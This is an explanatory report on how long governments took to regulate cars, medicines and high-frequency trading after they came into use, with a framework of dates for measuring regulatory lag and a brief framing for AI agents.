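# How long governments took to regulate technologies already in use, and what it means for AI agents

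## What counts as a delay in regulation?

Governments have usually written safety rules for a new technology after many people were already using it. Cars, medicines, the internet and social media all came into wide use before any authority imposed binding safety duties on the companies that made or ran them. AI agents are in that position now. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's email, with limited human oversight. Companies began selling agents widely in 2025, and in December 2026 few rules dealt with them specifically.

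Whether regulation is slow is partly a question about history, and people tend to answer it with the number of decades it took to regulate cars or drugs. These numbers are hard to use because writers measure different periods. For cars, one writer might count from the first sale to the first speed limit, and another from the first deaths to the first rule for manufacturers. Their answers can differ by decades even if they agree on all the facts.

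### General purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg popularized the term "general purpose technology" in a 1995 paper that called such technologies engines of growth. A general purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example. It let factory owners replace one central drive shaft with a motor on each machine, so they could arrange the machines in the order of the work, and it later made the computer possible.

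Whether the car counts as a general purpose technology depends on how strictly we read "across most of the economy." Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey give two definitions in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. The narrower one requires a technology to have many different uses. The broader one, which they prefer, requires only wide use, so it includes technologies that do a single thing nearly everywhere, such as the railway and the motor vehicle. The internet meets both definitions.

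Medicines are not a general-purpose technology because, although people take them everywhere, they belong to one sector, health care. Social media does not qualify either. Bekar and colleagues treat it as something that modern computing and communications made possible, and it is most simply described as an application of the internet.

All four are still worth comparing, because in all four mass use came before safety duties on the companies. The two misfits, medicines and social media, are useful because a set made up only of general purpose technologies could not show whether generality affects the delay. If medicines got rules much sooner than cars did, being confined to one sector may have helped. Social media, unlike the car and the early internet, was built on a network that governments had already decided how to treat.

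In 2011 the economic historian Alexander Field questioned whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to share a label. Bekar and colleagues reply that every abstraction hides differences and should be judged by whether it helps with the problem at hand. Their problem is modelling economic growth, so their defence does not automatically apply to regulation. For regulation, the similarity between the cases has to be shown from the dates.

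### Six dates and three lags

A general purpose technology rarely has a birthday. The electronic computer, in Bekar and colleagues' example, clearly was not one in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, and nobody can name the year in between when it changed. Any single starting year is therefore a choice, and the safer course is to record several dates for every technology:

- First sale: when the public could first buy or use a commercial version.
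- Mass use: when about a quarter of households or adults had it, or the nearest figure available.
- First widely reported serious harm: deaths, injuries or large losses that the press or officials publicly tied to the technology.
- First soft law: the first safety standard, code, guideline or pledge that no court or agency could enforce directly.
- First user rule: the first binding duty on the people who use the technology, such as a driving licence or a speed limit.
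- First maker rule: the first binding safety duty on the company that makes or runs the technology, with an authority to enforce it.

Regulatory lag is the time from a chosen starting date to the first rule that binds a technology's makers. The starting date can be first sale, mass use or first serious harm, so each technology has three lags, which measure different things. Suppose a machine sells to a few enthusiasts for thirty years, then becomes popular, and a legislature regulates its makers two years later. The lag is thirty-two years from first sale and two from mass use. Most of the longer lag is the time the machine took to become popular, which is hardly the legislature's fault. The lag from first serious harm comes closest to measuring how quickly a government reacts, but it depends on somebody noticing the harm and identifying its cause correctly. Where a company needs an authority's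 approval before it can sell a product, the lag can be zero or negative.

The length of a delay depends heavily on whether rules for users count as regulation, or only rules for makers. A speed limit, for example, binds the driver but leaves the design of the brakes to the manufacturer. If the count stops at the first rule for users, governments appear to have moved fast.

Whether a text is soft law depends on whether anyone can enforce it, and its name can be misleading. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article from the American Academy of Actuaries, Margan describes soft law as voluntary and dependent on moral pressure or reputation, but also lists guidelines, principles and standards among the forms that binding law can take.

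### An example from the stock market

The length of a delay can depend heavily on which dates are chosen, as it does for high-frequency trading. High-frequency firms use very fast computers to place and cancel large numbers of orders, hold shares for milliseconds to a few hours, and earn a tiny profit on each trade. This kind of trading became possible about 1998 and grew sharply from 2005. Households never adopted it, so mass use has to be measured by its share of trading instead. High-frequency firms carried out as much as two-thirds of US stock trades between 2008 and 2011, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014), a briefing for members of Congress.

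In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then rebounded. On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, approved new trading halts. Trading in a stock would stop for five minutes across all US exchanges if its price had moved by 10 per cent or more in the previous five minutes (SEC, 2010).

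The lag is twelve years counting from 1998, five years from 2005, and 35 days from the crash, and all three figures are correct.

The end date is open to argument too. The June 2010 rules bound the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own supervisory body, but not the trading firms. The halts can be called a maker rule if the exchange is seen as the company running the technology. If the technology is the trading algorithm, the relevant rules are those on the firms that run the algorithms, and these came later. Germany's parliament passed such a law in 2013, and it took effect on 15 May that year, according to *Frequently asked questions relating to the High-frequency Trading Act* (2013) from BaFin, the German financial regulator. BaFin's notice *High-frequency trading* (2013) explains that the law required high-frequency traders to get authorisation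 and investment firms using trading algorithms to meet special organisational requirements. In the United States, rules aimed specifically at high-frequency firms were still proposals in April 2016, when the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* described an SEC plan to make more of them register with FINRA and a Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) plan to impose risk controls on firms that trade heavily for themselves.

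| Counting from | To US trading halts, 10 June 2010 | To Germany's Act, 15 May 2013 | To US rules for the trading firms, only proposed by April 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use, about 1998 | 12 years | 15 years | more than 17 years |
| Rapid growth, 2005 | 5 years | 8 years | more than 10 years |
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | 35 days | 3 years | more than 5 years |

The SEC's 35-day response was fast, but the agency had a good deal to build on. It already supervised the exchanges, and the exchanges themselves proposed the new rules. Market-wide circuit breakers also existed, though they did not trigger on 6 May because the Dow was down about 9 per cent at its worst point and the lowest threshold was 10. In June the SEC approved a finer-grained version of this tool, as a pilot for S&P 500 stocks only. Two years later it approved the more lasting design, which stops trades outside a moving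 band of prices, as ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012) reported.

The SEC also acted before it had a full account of the crash. The two agencies' staffs published a preliminary report twelve days after the crash, but the final report came out on 1 October, nearly four months after the halts, according to a joint statement released by the SEC (2010). Investigators concluded that high-frequency trading had not caused the crash but may have made it worse. So "first serious harm" refers here to an event only partly connected to the technology, even though it seems the firmest of the starting dates.

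### The pacing problem

Most discussion of regulatory delay rests on the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than law can adapt. Margan uses the term only when the gap is inordinate and considers some gap normal, even sensible. Regulators may wait to avoid stifling a new industry, or because they want evidence that a product will survive before they work for years on rules for it. But by the time a technology's harms are clear, it has become expensive to change, a problem theorists call the Collingridge dilemma.

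Other causes are less deliberate. An ordinary US rule goes through drafting, public comment and revision, which can take years, and several agencies may each have a claim to regulate the same product. But some companies plan around the gap. Margan describes "regulatory entrepreneurs", with the ride-hailing company Uber as the model, that enter a business where the law is unclear or hostile, grow fast, and then mobilize their customers to lobby for friendlier law. Part of the lag therefore comes from business strategy, which explanations based only on the speed of technology leave out.

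Cultural lag is the older version of the idea. The American sociologist William Ogburn coined the phrase in *Social Change* (1922) for the time customs, beliefs and institutions take to adjust to new physical things. His example was the car, which became fast well before societies built roads to suit it. Cultural lag covers all of social life, while the pacing problem concerns only law and usually includes the claim that the gap is widening.

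Early critics of cultural lag complained that nobody could measure it, since there is no common scale for a machine and a moral belief. In 1959 the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that calling an institution late means judging that it ought to have changed already, and that the word "lag" makes that judgement look like a fact about time. His objection also applies to regulatory lag. Dating a maker rule makes the delay measurable, but a count of years cannot show that the rule should have come sooner.

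### Was the law ever absent?

A more basic objection is that contract, liability and criminal law apply to any technology from the day it is first sold. Governments also often help to create the technologies they are later accused of being slow to regulate. Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm made this argument about AI in *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023). They take the phrase "law-lag narrative" from the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff and trace the idea to the economist Thorstein Veblen in the early twentieth century. In their view, the story that AI caught lawmakers by surprise obscures years of public strategy and funding, such as the $140 million that the US National Science Foundation announced in May 2023 for seven new AI research institutes.

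High-frequency trading strongly supports them. The SEC made major rules in both of the starting years in the table above, 1998 and 2005. In December 1998 it issued rules for alternative trading systems, the computer networks that match buyers and sellers outside the traditional exchanges. These networks then handled about 15 per cent of US stock volume, and the Congressional Research Service's *Alternative Trading Systems* (1999) was already reporting concern about a "regulatory gap". In 2000 the SEC told exchanges to quote prices in decimals instead of fractions, and in 2005 it adopted rules to protect investors from trades at worse prices than other venues were showing. Decimal prices made traditional dealing less profitable. The other two reforms helped to spread trading over many competing venues, which gave fast computers small price differences to exploit. Congressional Research Service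 analysts concluded that the three reforms appear to have promoted high-frequency trading. Traflet and Gruver's *The Quixotic Quest for Fairness* (2015) goes further, arguing that high-frequency trading could not exist on its present scale if the SEC had not spent decades weakening the old exchange system in the name of fairness to small investors.

Authorities also applied older laws to the traders. New York's attorney general investigated exchanges and trading firms under the state's general securities fraud statute. The SEC pursued spoofing, the placing of fake orders to move a price, as ordinary market manipulation, although the term does not appear in federal securities law.

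So some law did apply in the twelve years before June 2010, but I think most readers of the record would agree that it had gaps.

The 1998, 2000 and 2005 reforms dealt with competition and price, and none required firms to test their algorithms or be able to switch them off. Public funding does not impose a safety duty either. The objection is strong against the claim that the state did nothing, but much weaker against the narrower claim that a particular kind of duty did not yet exist.

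### What the dates can and cannot measure

The six dates can support only that narrower claim. They show how long companies could sell or run a technology without a specific, enforceable safety duty. They also show whether soft law came before or after the first serious harm, and whether governments put duties on users before they put any on makers.

The dates do not measure the effect of general law in the meantime. A ten-year lag counts the same whether courts regularly made manufacturers pay for injuries during those years or threw the claims out, although the two situations are very different. The dates also do not measure the quality of a rule. The count ends with the first maker rule, however weak, and does not start again if the technology later outgrows its rules.

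Lags also differ by country. High-frequency traders in Germany came under their own Act while American regulators were still drafting rules, so a technology's lag has to be measured separately for each country. Where no rule for a technology's makers exists yet, the lag is still growing and only its minimum length is known. Leaving such cases out makes governments look faster than they are.

The choice of technologies also limits what this report can show. It covers cars, medicines, the internet and social media because each spread widely before governments regulated it, and it leaves out nuclear power, which began under government control. The four histories can show how long delays lasted, but not how often governments avoided them.

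## How long did it take to regulate the automobile?

People cite the car both as a technology that governments regulated far too early and as one they regulated far too late. A British law of 1865 required a man carrying a red flag to walk in front of self-propelled vehicles. In the United States, Congress put no general safety duty on car manufacturers until 1966, about seventy years after Americans could first buy a car. In between, American governments wrote many rules, nearly all of them for drivers.

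### The red flag law

In the 1860s the self-propelled vehicles on British roads were steam traction engines, which hauled loads and powered farm equipment. An Act of 1861 limited them to 12 tons and 10 miles an hour, according to Public Record Office Victoria, an Australian state archive. The amending Act of 1865 cut the speed limit to 4 miles an hour on country roads and 2 in towns, and required a crew of at least three for each engine. One crew member had to walk sixty yards ahead with a red flag and warn people with horses, because the engines frightened the animals.

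Parliament loosened the rule in 1878, but accounts differ about how much. Motor Sport's *Red Flag*, a 1993 magazine article, says that the 1878 Act removed the flag and that many historians still get this wrong. But according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a speaker in the House of Commons on 30 June 1896 listed the flag among the rules then in force, with the attendant now only 20 yards ahead. Local bye-laws may explain the conflict. Either way, someone still had to walk in front. In January 1896 a constable in Kent chased and stopped William Arnold, who had imported a Benz from Germany and was driving it at about eight miles an hour with nobody walking ahead. Arnold had to pay more than £4 in fines and costs.

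Later that year, Parliament exempted cars from the red flag law, though histories often say it repealed the law. The UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, in force from 14 November, created a class of "light locomotives" weighing under three tons and freed them from the old restrictions. They could travel at up to 14 miles an hour, or less where the Local Government Board set a lower limit, and had to carry a bell or something equally audible. Heavy steam engines stayed under the older Acts.

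*Traffic in Towns*, the British government's 1963 report on urban traffic, says in its chapter *The growth of motor traffic* that the Acts protected the railways from steam coaches and then kept the car from taking root "for a few years". It dates the first car on British roads to 1888, so the law delayed cars by eight years at most. This account is more believable than Emilio Kyprianou's on the Open University's law school blog, which calls the law a "crushing blow" to the early industry and blames stagecoach and railway companies that feared the car would replace them, because there was no car to fear in 1865. By 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles.

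The delay may have been longer if British engineers would otherwise have developed light steam cars in the 1860s and 1870s. The trade paper Commercial Motor suggested something like this in *Highway Bridges* (1905), complaining that the 4 mph limit had diverted engineers towards heavy engines that could succeed at low speed. This is plausible, but the paper was an interested party writing forty years later, and no one can check what engineers would have built without the limit.

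The story of the man and his flag is still used in political arguments. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, opens with it as a classic case of precaution that delays a technology's benefits and guards against the wrong risk. The criticism about the wrong risk is fair, since a rule about frightened horses did little to address the dangers of fast cars. But Parliament was slow to update an old law rather than quick to regulate the car. It had written the rule for traction engines, and for about eight years it left the same rule in place for cars, which were much lighter and which the rule's drafters had never seen.

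### Rules for drivers

American car owners knew that the same could happen to their cars. Cities had already banned an earlier steam car, and pedestrians resented rich motorists who spooked horses and hit people. *Right or Privilege?* (Pinski, 2022), a dissertation on California's driving licences, describes how motorists therefore worked with officials and safety advocates to get rules they could accept. Vermont passed its own flag law in 1894 but later repealed it. The rules that lasted were milder. Connecticut set a statewide speed limit for cars in 1901, and over the following years the states introduced registration and drivers' licences.

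Licences suited nearly everyone who had a say. Legislators could respond to the deaths without changing how companies built cars or making most voters drive less. Car clubs and manufacturers could support suspending licences because it blamed a reckless minority and left ordinary motorists alone. In the 1920s and 1930s insurers, car clubs and manufacturers regularly worked with officials on this basis, and courts in California helped by holding that driving was a privilege, not a right. Pinski adds that for much of the century most experts on cars considered crashes largely inevitable. Together with the blame placed on bad drivers, this belief left little reason to demand changes from manufacturers.

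Even the rules for drivers varied widely from state to state, so safety organisations drafted a model code for legislatures to copy. In 1966, a House committee said these organisations had spent 40 years asking states to adopt at least minimum uniform statutes, "with lamentable lack of success" (quoted in Richard Weingroff, *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, Federal Highway Administration, 2003). By that count, this soft law began in the mid-1920s.

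As a senator from Missouri, Harry Truman found that only seven or eight jurisdictions required drivers to know anything about driving. In Missouri, anyone could buy a licence for 25 cents at the corner drugstore, and the state treated licences as a way to raise revenue. Truman's bill would have required drivers to have certain qualifications before they could cross a state line. The Senate passed it twice and the House killed it twice, on the ground that it took away states' rights, as Truman recalled in a speech published by the Truman Library (1946). Constitutional concerns therefore explain part of the American delay. Congress was reluctant to regulate drivers at all, long before anyone seriously asked it to regulate the factories.

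### Truman's conferences

As president, Truman turned to persuasion. Road deaths had fallen to 23,823 in 1943, when the government rationed petrol and tyres, but they rose again as soon as the war ended. On 8 May 1946 Truman opened a Highway Safety Conference in Washington for about 2,000 officials, civic leaders and technicians. He warned that Congress would not "stand idly by" for ever, but admitted that it had done so for 25 years. He also stated the principle behind this approach: "Safety is fundamentally a private and personal responsibility".

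The conference produced an Action Program, which later meetings in 1947, 1949, 1951 and 1952 revised and promoted. It recommended that states and cities adopt the uniform code, keep proper accident records, teach road safety in schools, enforce traffic laws, build safer roads, license drivers, inspect vehicles and keep the public informed. It did not recommend that manufacturers change the design of their cars, and it carried no penalties. From 1948 the organisers scored states and cities on their progress, which was about the most pressure they could apply.

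Some states did respond, and by June 1947 only one state had no licensing law, though Truman thought many of the laws were still meant to raise revenue. In 1949 he told delegates that a person leaving an asylum in Missouri could still get a licence at the drugstore. The conference chairman, General Philip Fleming, decided that the programme itself was sound and that the trouble was its "uneven application". That is a weak defence, because the programme was voluntary and depended on states choosing to apply it.

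Truman claimed in 1947 that the new effort deserved most of the credit for saving at least 6,500 lives. The estimate came from a drop in the death rate, from 12 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1941 to 9.8 in 1946. But the rate had been falling for years, from 14.7 in 1937, and the 1946 drop began in May, the month of the conference, before any state could have passed a law, hired examiners and retrained its drivers. The targets are a better test of the effort. Supporters wanted a rate of 6 by 1949, but it was about 7.5 in 1950. The 1949 conference then aimed for 5 within three years, but the rate in 1952 was 7.3. Meanwhile, annual deaths dipped to 31,701 in 1949, then climbed to 38,000 in 1952 because Americans were driving so much more.

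At the last of these meetings, Governor Dan Thornton of Colorado tried to frighten the states into action by reading out imaginary headlines from 1962 or 1972. The headlines had the federal government giving drivers their exams, trying traffic offenders in its own courts, keeping national accident records and passing a 50-mile-an-hour speed limit. They all concerned drivers, and none mentioned a federal rule for Ford or General Motors.

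### Eisenhower's campaigns and Ford's safety package

Dwight Eisenhower kept the method and brought in business leaders to run it. Harlow Curtice, the president of General Motors, chaired the President's Action Committee for Traffic Safety from 1954 and found private money to pay its staff director. The committee's best-known idea was Safe Driving Day, when the whole country would try to go 24 hours without an accident. On the first, 15 December 1954, 51 people died, compared with 60 on the matching Wednesday a year earlier. On the second, 1 December 1955, 89 people died, compared with 81 on the comparable day in 1954. There was no third Safe Driving Day, and the staff director later called it a gimmick.

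By then engineers knew a good deal about protecting car occupants in a crash. Researchers at Cornell University's medical college reported in 1955 that occupants were about twice as safe if they stayed inside the vehicle, which supported using seat belts and stronger door latches. They also reported that padding and energy-absorbing steering wheels would help people who stayed inside. Ford had been running crash tests for two years and used the results in its 1956 cars, which had a steering wheel that gave way slowly, better door locks, a safer mirror, and optional belts and padding. Ford also offered the specifications free to its competitors.

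The industry remembered what followed as "Ford sold safety and Chevy sold cars". Chevrolet's lead over Ford widened sharply that year, and one explanation was that buyers took the safety features as a sign that Fords crashed more. The evidence that safety did not sell is weaker than the saying's fame suggests, because sales of a whole model range also depend on styling, price and much else. The National Safety Council's magazine reported soon afterwards that no optional feature in Ford's history had caught on as fast in its first year as the belts and padding. American Motors, which had dropped belts because customers found them a nuisance in 1949, was praising them again by 1957. Still, manufacturers believed that safety did not sell, so each had a reason not to go first. No rule existed that would have removed that reason by requiring all of them to act.

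### How Congress turned to the manufacturers

After its long fall, the death rate rose from 5.2 in 1961 to 5.3 in 1962, 5.4 in 1963 and 5.6 in 1964, when 47,700 people died. Before this rise, officials could always say that driving was getting safer even if the total number of deaths was growing.

Congress moved in small steps at first. In 1964 Representative Kenneth Roberts of Alabama finally won a law requiring safety equipment in cars the federal government bought. A list of 17 items followed in June 1965, including belt anchorages, padded dashboards, impact-absorbing steering columns and a dual braking system. Companies had to meet these requirements only if they wanted to sell cars to the government. A separate 1965 measure invited states to run highway safety programmes under voluntary federal standards, but a year later the House Public Works Committee found that it had achieved "no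 real progress".

Experts were also changing how they thought about crashes. William Haddon, a physician who worked for New York State's health department, argued that road injuries were a public health problem like any other, and that officials should study their causes instead of lecturing the victims. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then an assistant secretary of labor, spread the idea and in 1964 hired a young lawyer named Ralph Nader as a part-time consultant. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) describes how Nader used the idea in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965. The book blamed the design of cars for deaths that others blamed on drivers, and singled out General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair as prone to skid and roll over. Nader told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that drivers would always make mistakes, so the car should be a "second line of defense". He also charged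 that the industry had paid for the safety campaigns because they were cheaper than safer cars. Curtice's role on Eisenhower's committee gives that charge some support but doesn't prove the motive.

General Motors made Nader famous by having him investigated. Shortly before the book came out, the company hired a lawyer, who hired private detectives to look for discrediting information about him. They asked Nader's friends and relatives about his politics, his religion and why he was unmarried. The company admitted on 9 March 1966 that it had investigated him, and its president, James Roche, apologised at a televised Senate hearing on 22 March. It later paid Nader $425,000 to settle a lawsuit.

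The push for a law began before the scandal. The Senate hearings started in March 1965, eight months before the book, and President Lyndon Johnson sent Congress a bill on 2 March 1966, a week before General Motors admitted anything. Johnson's bill only allowed the government to set standards for cars. After the scandal, Congress made them compulsory. The manufacturers at first wanted no bill, but ended up asking for mandatory standards with a role for a body run by the states. The Senate passed the vehicle bill 76 to 0 on 24 June, and the House passed its own version in August, also unanimously. Johnson signed the law on 9 September.

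The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act covered every new car sold in the country, including imports. According to the University of Delaware Library's summary, officials had to issue initial standards by 31 January 1967 and revised ones a year later, and manufacturers had to tell buyers, dealers and the government about safety defects. A companion act required states to run highway safety programmes or lose some of their federal road money. Haddon became the first head of the agency that is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

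### The six dates

For the United States, the dates come out as follows.

| Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | About 1896 | The Duryea brothers built thirteen cars of one design for sale |
| Mass use | About 1920 | Roughly 8 million cars for 24 million households |
| First widely reported serious harm | 1899 | An electric taxi killed Henry Bliss in New York |
| First soft law | Mid-1920s | Model traffic code for the states |
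| First user rule | 1901 | Connecticut's speed limit, leaving aside Vermont's flag law of 1894 |
| First maker rule | 1966 | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act |

The regulatory lag was therefore about 70 years from the first sale, 67 from the first death and 46 from mass use. The first rule for users came about five years after the first sale.

The end date could be set about five years earlier, because a few states, including Wisconsin, began to require seat belts in new cars in the early 1960s. That would make little difference to lags this long. The exact year of mass use also matters little, since even a date as late as 1930 leaves a delay of 36 years.

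Regulation seems to have taken so long partly because the deaths were scattered. Truman complained that nobody reacted to them as they would to the loss of a whole town. The framing of the problem also mattered, because forty years of sincere effort focused on drivers and state legislatures and kept vehicle design off the agenda, while the death toll passed a million in 1951.

### What did the 1966 law achieve?

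The death rate is far lower now than in 1966, and supporters of regulation often cite only that comparison. Most figures below are Weingroff's, and those for 1921, 1966 and 2023 come from federal highway statistics. The official series and the National Safety Council's older counts differ somewhat, so small gaps between years mean little.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
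| 1921 | about 13,000 | about 24 |
| 1937 | 39,643 | 14.7 |
| 1946 | 33,500 | 9.8 |
| 1956 | 39,628 | 6.4 |
| 1966 | about 50,900 | 5.5 |
| 1972 | 54,589 | 4.3 |
| 1992 | 39,230 | 1.7 |
| 2002 | 42,815 | 1.5 |
| 2023 | about 40,900 | 1.3 |

At the 1966 death rate per mile, the miles that Americans drove in 2002 would have killed about 156,000 people instead of 42,815. This comparison doesn't show that the 1966 Act caused the difference, because the death rate was also falling before regulation. In 1957 the National Safety Council's magazine calculated that the 1937 rate would have meant 92,600 deaths in 1956 instead of about 40,000. The same reasoning would credit that earlier drop to safety campaigns such as Safe Driving Day.

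A fairer comparison is how fast the rate fell in each period. It fell by a little over 4 per cent a year between 1937 and 1956, without federal standards for car design, and by about 3.5 per cent a year between 1966 and 2002, with them. These figures alone don't show that the law sped up the decline, but it may still have helped. The rate had been rising since 1961, and the earlier decline might not have resumed without the law. Further reductions also probably get harder once the easiest ones have been made, so matching the earlier pace may have required more than the earlier methods.

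Other things were also saving lives. Roads with controlled access, like the Interstates that the government began to fund heavily in 1956, had death rates a quarter to a half of those on older roads. The biggest drop in deaths of the period came after Arab producers cut off oil supplies in October 1973 and Congress pushed states to adopt a 55-mile-an-hour limit. Deaths fell from 54,052 in 1973 to 45,196 in 1974. Cars had hardly changed in that year, but people drove more slowly, and probably also less.

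Some economists would argue that drivers in safer cars take more risks and so endanger pedestrians. This is possible, and it could cancel part of the benefit that crash tests predict. But the total death rate includes pedestrians, so any such effect would already have made the fall in that rate smaller.

Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), report that NHTSA's own research suggests much of the reduction would have happened anyway, for reasons other than safety technology. Both are lawyers who have studied the agency for decades and, on the whole, want it to regulate more. The most defensible conclusion is that the standards saved lives, since belts and better latches protect people in crashes, but account for only part of the reduction. The standards also needed rules for users to support them. Manufacturers had to fit belts from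 the late 1960s, but many Americans didn't wear them until states began requiring it in the 1980s.

### From rules to recalls

NHTSA, the agency that Congress created in 1966, was meant to write standards, and Mashaw and Harfst find that it mostly did so until about 1974. Some of the standards forced companies to adopt technology they did not want. The companies sued before the rules took effect, and the courts threw out enough rules to make writing them slow and risky. The public objected too, above all to devices that pushed drivers to buckle up. Judges and Congress were much more supportive when the agency ordered recalls of defective cars. By the mid-1980s it had largely stopped writing new rules and relied on recalls instead.

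In 1991 Congress began ordering the agency to make rules again, though most of these orders came in statutes passed after 2000. This time the agency typically waited until manufacturers had put a technology into many of their cars, or planned to, and then required it in the rest. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, is one example. The companies had little reason to sue over equipment they were already installing. Mashaw and Harfst think this deference to manufacturers may have cost lives, and cite the long fight over airbags as evidence. Meanwhile, recalls grew until in some years they covered more vehicles than Americans bought new, with no demonstrable effect on overall safety.

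Other scholars doubt that the decline was so steep. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the data do not support the claims of fewer rules and surging recalls. The two sides disagree partly because they use different methods. One studies a single agency closely, while the other counts rules across the whole government. Counting cannot easily distinguish a rule that forces a new technology from one that copies what companies already do, and that distinction matters a good deal for car safety.

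By 2017 the agency's main tools also included star ratings for new cars, voluntary agreements with the industry and written guidance. It was taking the same approach to self-driving vehicles, preferring policy statements that it called non-binding, though it left open the possibility of enforcing them through recalls.

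## How long did it take to regulate medicines?

Congress first put safety duties on the makers of medicines in 1902, sixty-four years before it did the same to carmakers, but that law covered only vaccines and antitoxins. Until 1938, companies could legally sell most other drugs without testing them, even if they were poisonous, as long as the label was accurate. They did not have to show that a drug worked until 1962.

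In *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which now reviews American medicines, traces federal control back further, to an 1813 Act on supplying reliable smallpox vaccine and an 1848 Act under which customs officers inspected imported drugs. Neither set rules for American drug companies. In 1880 the chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture recommended a national food and drug law, and members of Congress introduced more than 100 bills over the next 25 years.

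### Vaccines and antitoxins, 1902

Diphtheria killed many children in the nineteenth century. In the 1890s researchers found that they could inject a horse with diphtheria toxin, collect serum containing antibodies from its blood, and treat patients with this antitoxin. The death rate among diphtheria patients in Paris hospitals fell from 52 to 25 per cent with the antitoxin, according to Parascandola's *The Public Health Service and the Control of Biologics*. New York City and a federal laboratory were producing it by early 1895, and drug companies soon followed.

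Officials saw the risk almost at once. In November 1894 the Prussian board of health decided to test all serum for purity and strength before use. *The Diphtheria Cure*, a journal note of March 1895, records that an American health official, Dr Kinyoun, reported the decision and predicted that sellers would soon put worthless antitoxin on the American market. Congress did not act on the problem for seven years.

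The disaster that led to the first American law on drug makers happened in St. Louis in the autumn of 1901, when thirteen children died of tetanus after treatment with diphtheria antitoxin. Junod (2002), in *Biologics Centennial*, describes how investigators traced the serum to a horse named Jim, which had given more than 30 quarts of antitoxin before it caught tetanus. The city's own Board of Health had produced the serum, and two officials had let some of the contaminated supply go out instead of destroying it. Soon after the St. Louis deaths, nine children in New Jersey died from contaminated smallpox vaccine.

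The medical society of the District of Columbia proposed a bill requiring makers of vaccines, serums and antitoxins to hold a federal licence, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed it on 1 July 1902 with no publicity. Government scientists inspected the makers' premises and regularly tested their products. Four firms went out of business after the law took effect, according to *An Analysis of the United States and United Kingdom Smallpox Epidemics (1901–5)*.

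Licensing did not remove the danger. In 1955 some lots of the new polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a licensed manufacturer, contained live virus. Parascandola counts 71 cases of paralysis and 11 deaths.

### Honest labels, 1906

The Food and Drugs Act of 30 June 1906 covered the other medicines, but it mostly regulated their labels. Journalists had exposed filthy meat-packing plants and "patent medicines", branded remedies that claimed to cure almost anything, and a coalition of reformers and professional groups pushed the bill through. The Act banned adulterated and misbranded drugs from trade between states. A drug had to match the strength and purity its maker claimed. Unless its label stated a different standard, a drug sold under a standard name also had to meet the tests in the US Pharmacopeia, a reference book that eleven physicians had started in 1820. The Pharmacopeia, which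 began as soft law, therefore became partly enforceable after 86 years.

Labels also had to state the amount of certain substances, including alcohol, morphine, cocaine and heroin. Companies could keep using these substances as long as they disclosed them, according to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Drug Advertising Pre and Post Pure Food and Drug Act*.

The Act did not require a drug to be safe. David Cavers, a law professor who helped to draft its replacement, wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that officials could not stop the sale of a lethal drug if it met its own standard of potency and carried an accurate label.

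Federal officials also had little power over false cures. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act banned false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity, but not about what it could treat. Congress banned false cure claims the next year, but only if the seller intended to defraud, so a seller who sincerely believed in a useless remedy had done nothing illegal. The government spent ten years and $75,000 getting tuberculosis claims off the label of "B & M", a former horse liniment. The producer of Banbar, a weed extract that diabetics took in place of insulin, was acquitted.

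### The 1933 bill

By 1933 the FDA wanted a new law, but its officials could not spend public money on lobbying Congress. Instead they assembled an exhibition of products that the 1906 Act allowed. A journalist named it the Chamber of Horrors. *Part II* of the FDA's agency history says the exhibition included an eyelash dye that had permanently blinded at least one woman and a radium tonic that slowly killed the people who drank it.

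Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the reform bill on 12 June 1933, and Congress took five years and a day to finish work on it. Cavers, who called himself "a biased judge" of the campaign, described the reasons in detail. The drug industry attacked the bill clause by clause, and apple growers fought the rules on pesticide residues. Most newspapers and large magazines ignored or opposed the bill, which Cavers blames on their fear of losing advertising. By 1936 the House and Senate had each passed a version, but they disagreed over whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, should control drug advertising. The House rejected a compromise by 190 votes to 70. The Senate passed the bill again in March 1937, but the House had still not voted on it when patients began to die that autumn.

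No version of the bill up to then required a company to get permission before selling a new drug. Cavers thought Congress would never have accepted a general licensing system, and he doubted that the science was ready for one.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective drug for streptococcal infections, and patients took it as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet liquid used as antifreeze. The laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 shipments from early September.

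Diethylene glycol, the solvent in the elixir, destroys the kidneys. The company did not test the elixir on animals, although several medical journals had already reported that the solvent was toxic (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981). Many of the victims were children with sore throats. Victims were ill and in severe pain for one to three weeks, and doctors had no antidote.

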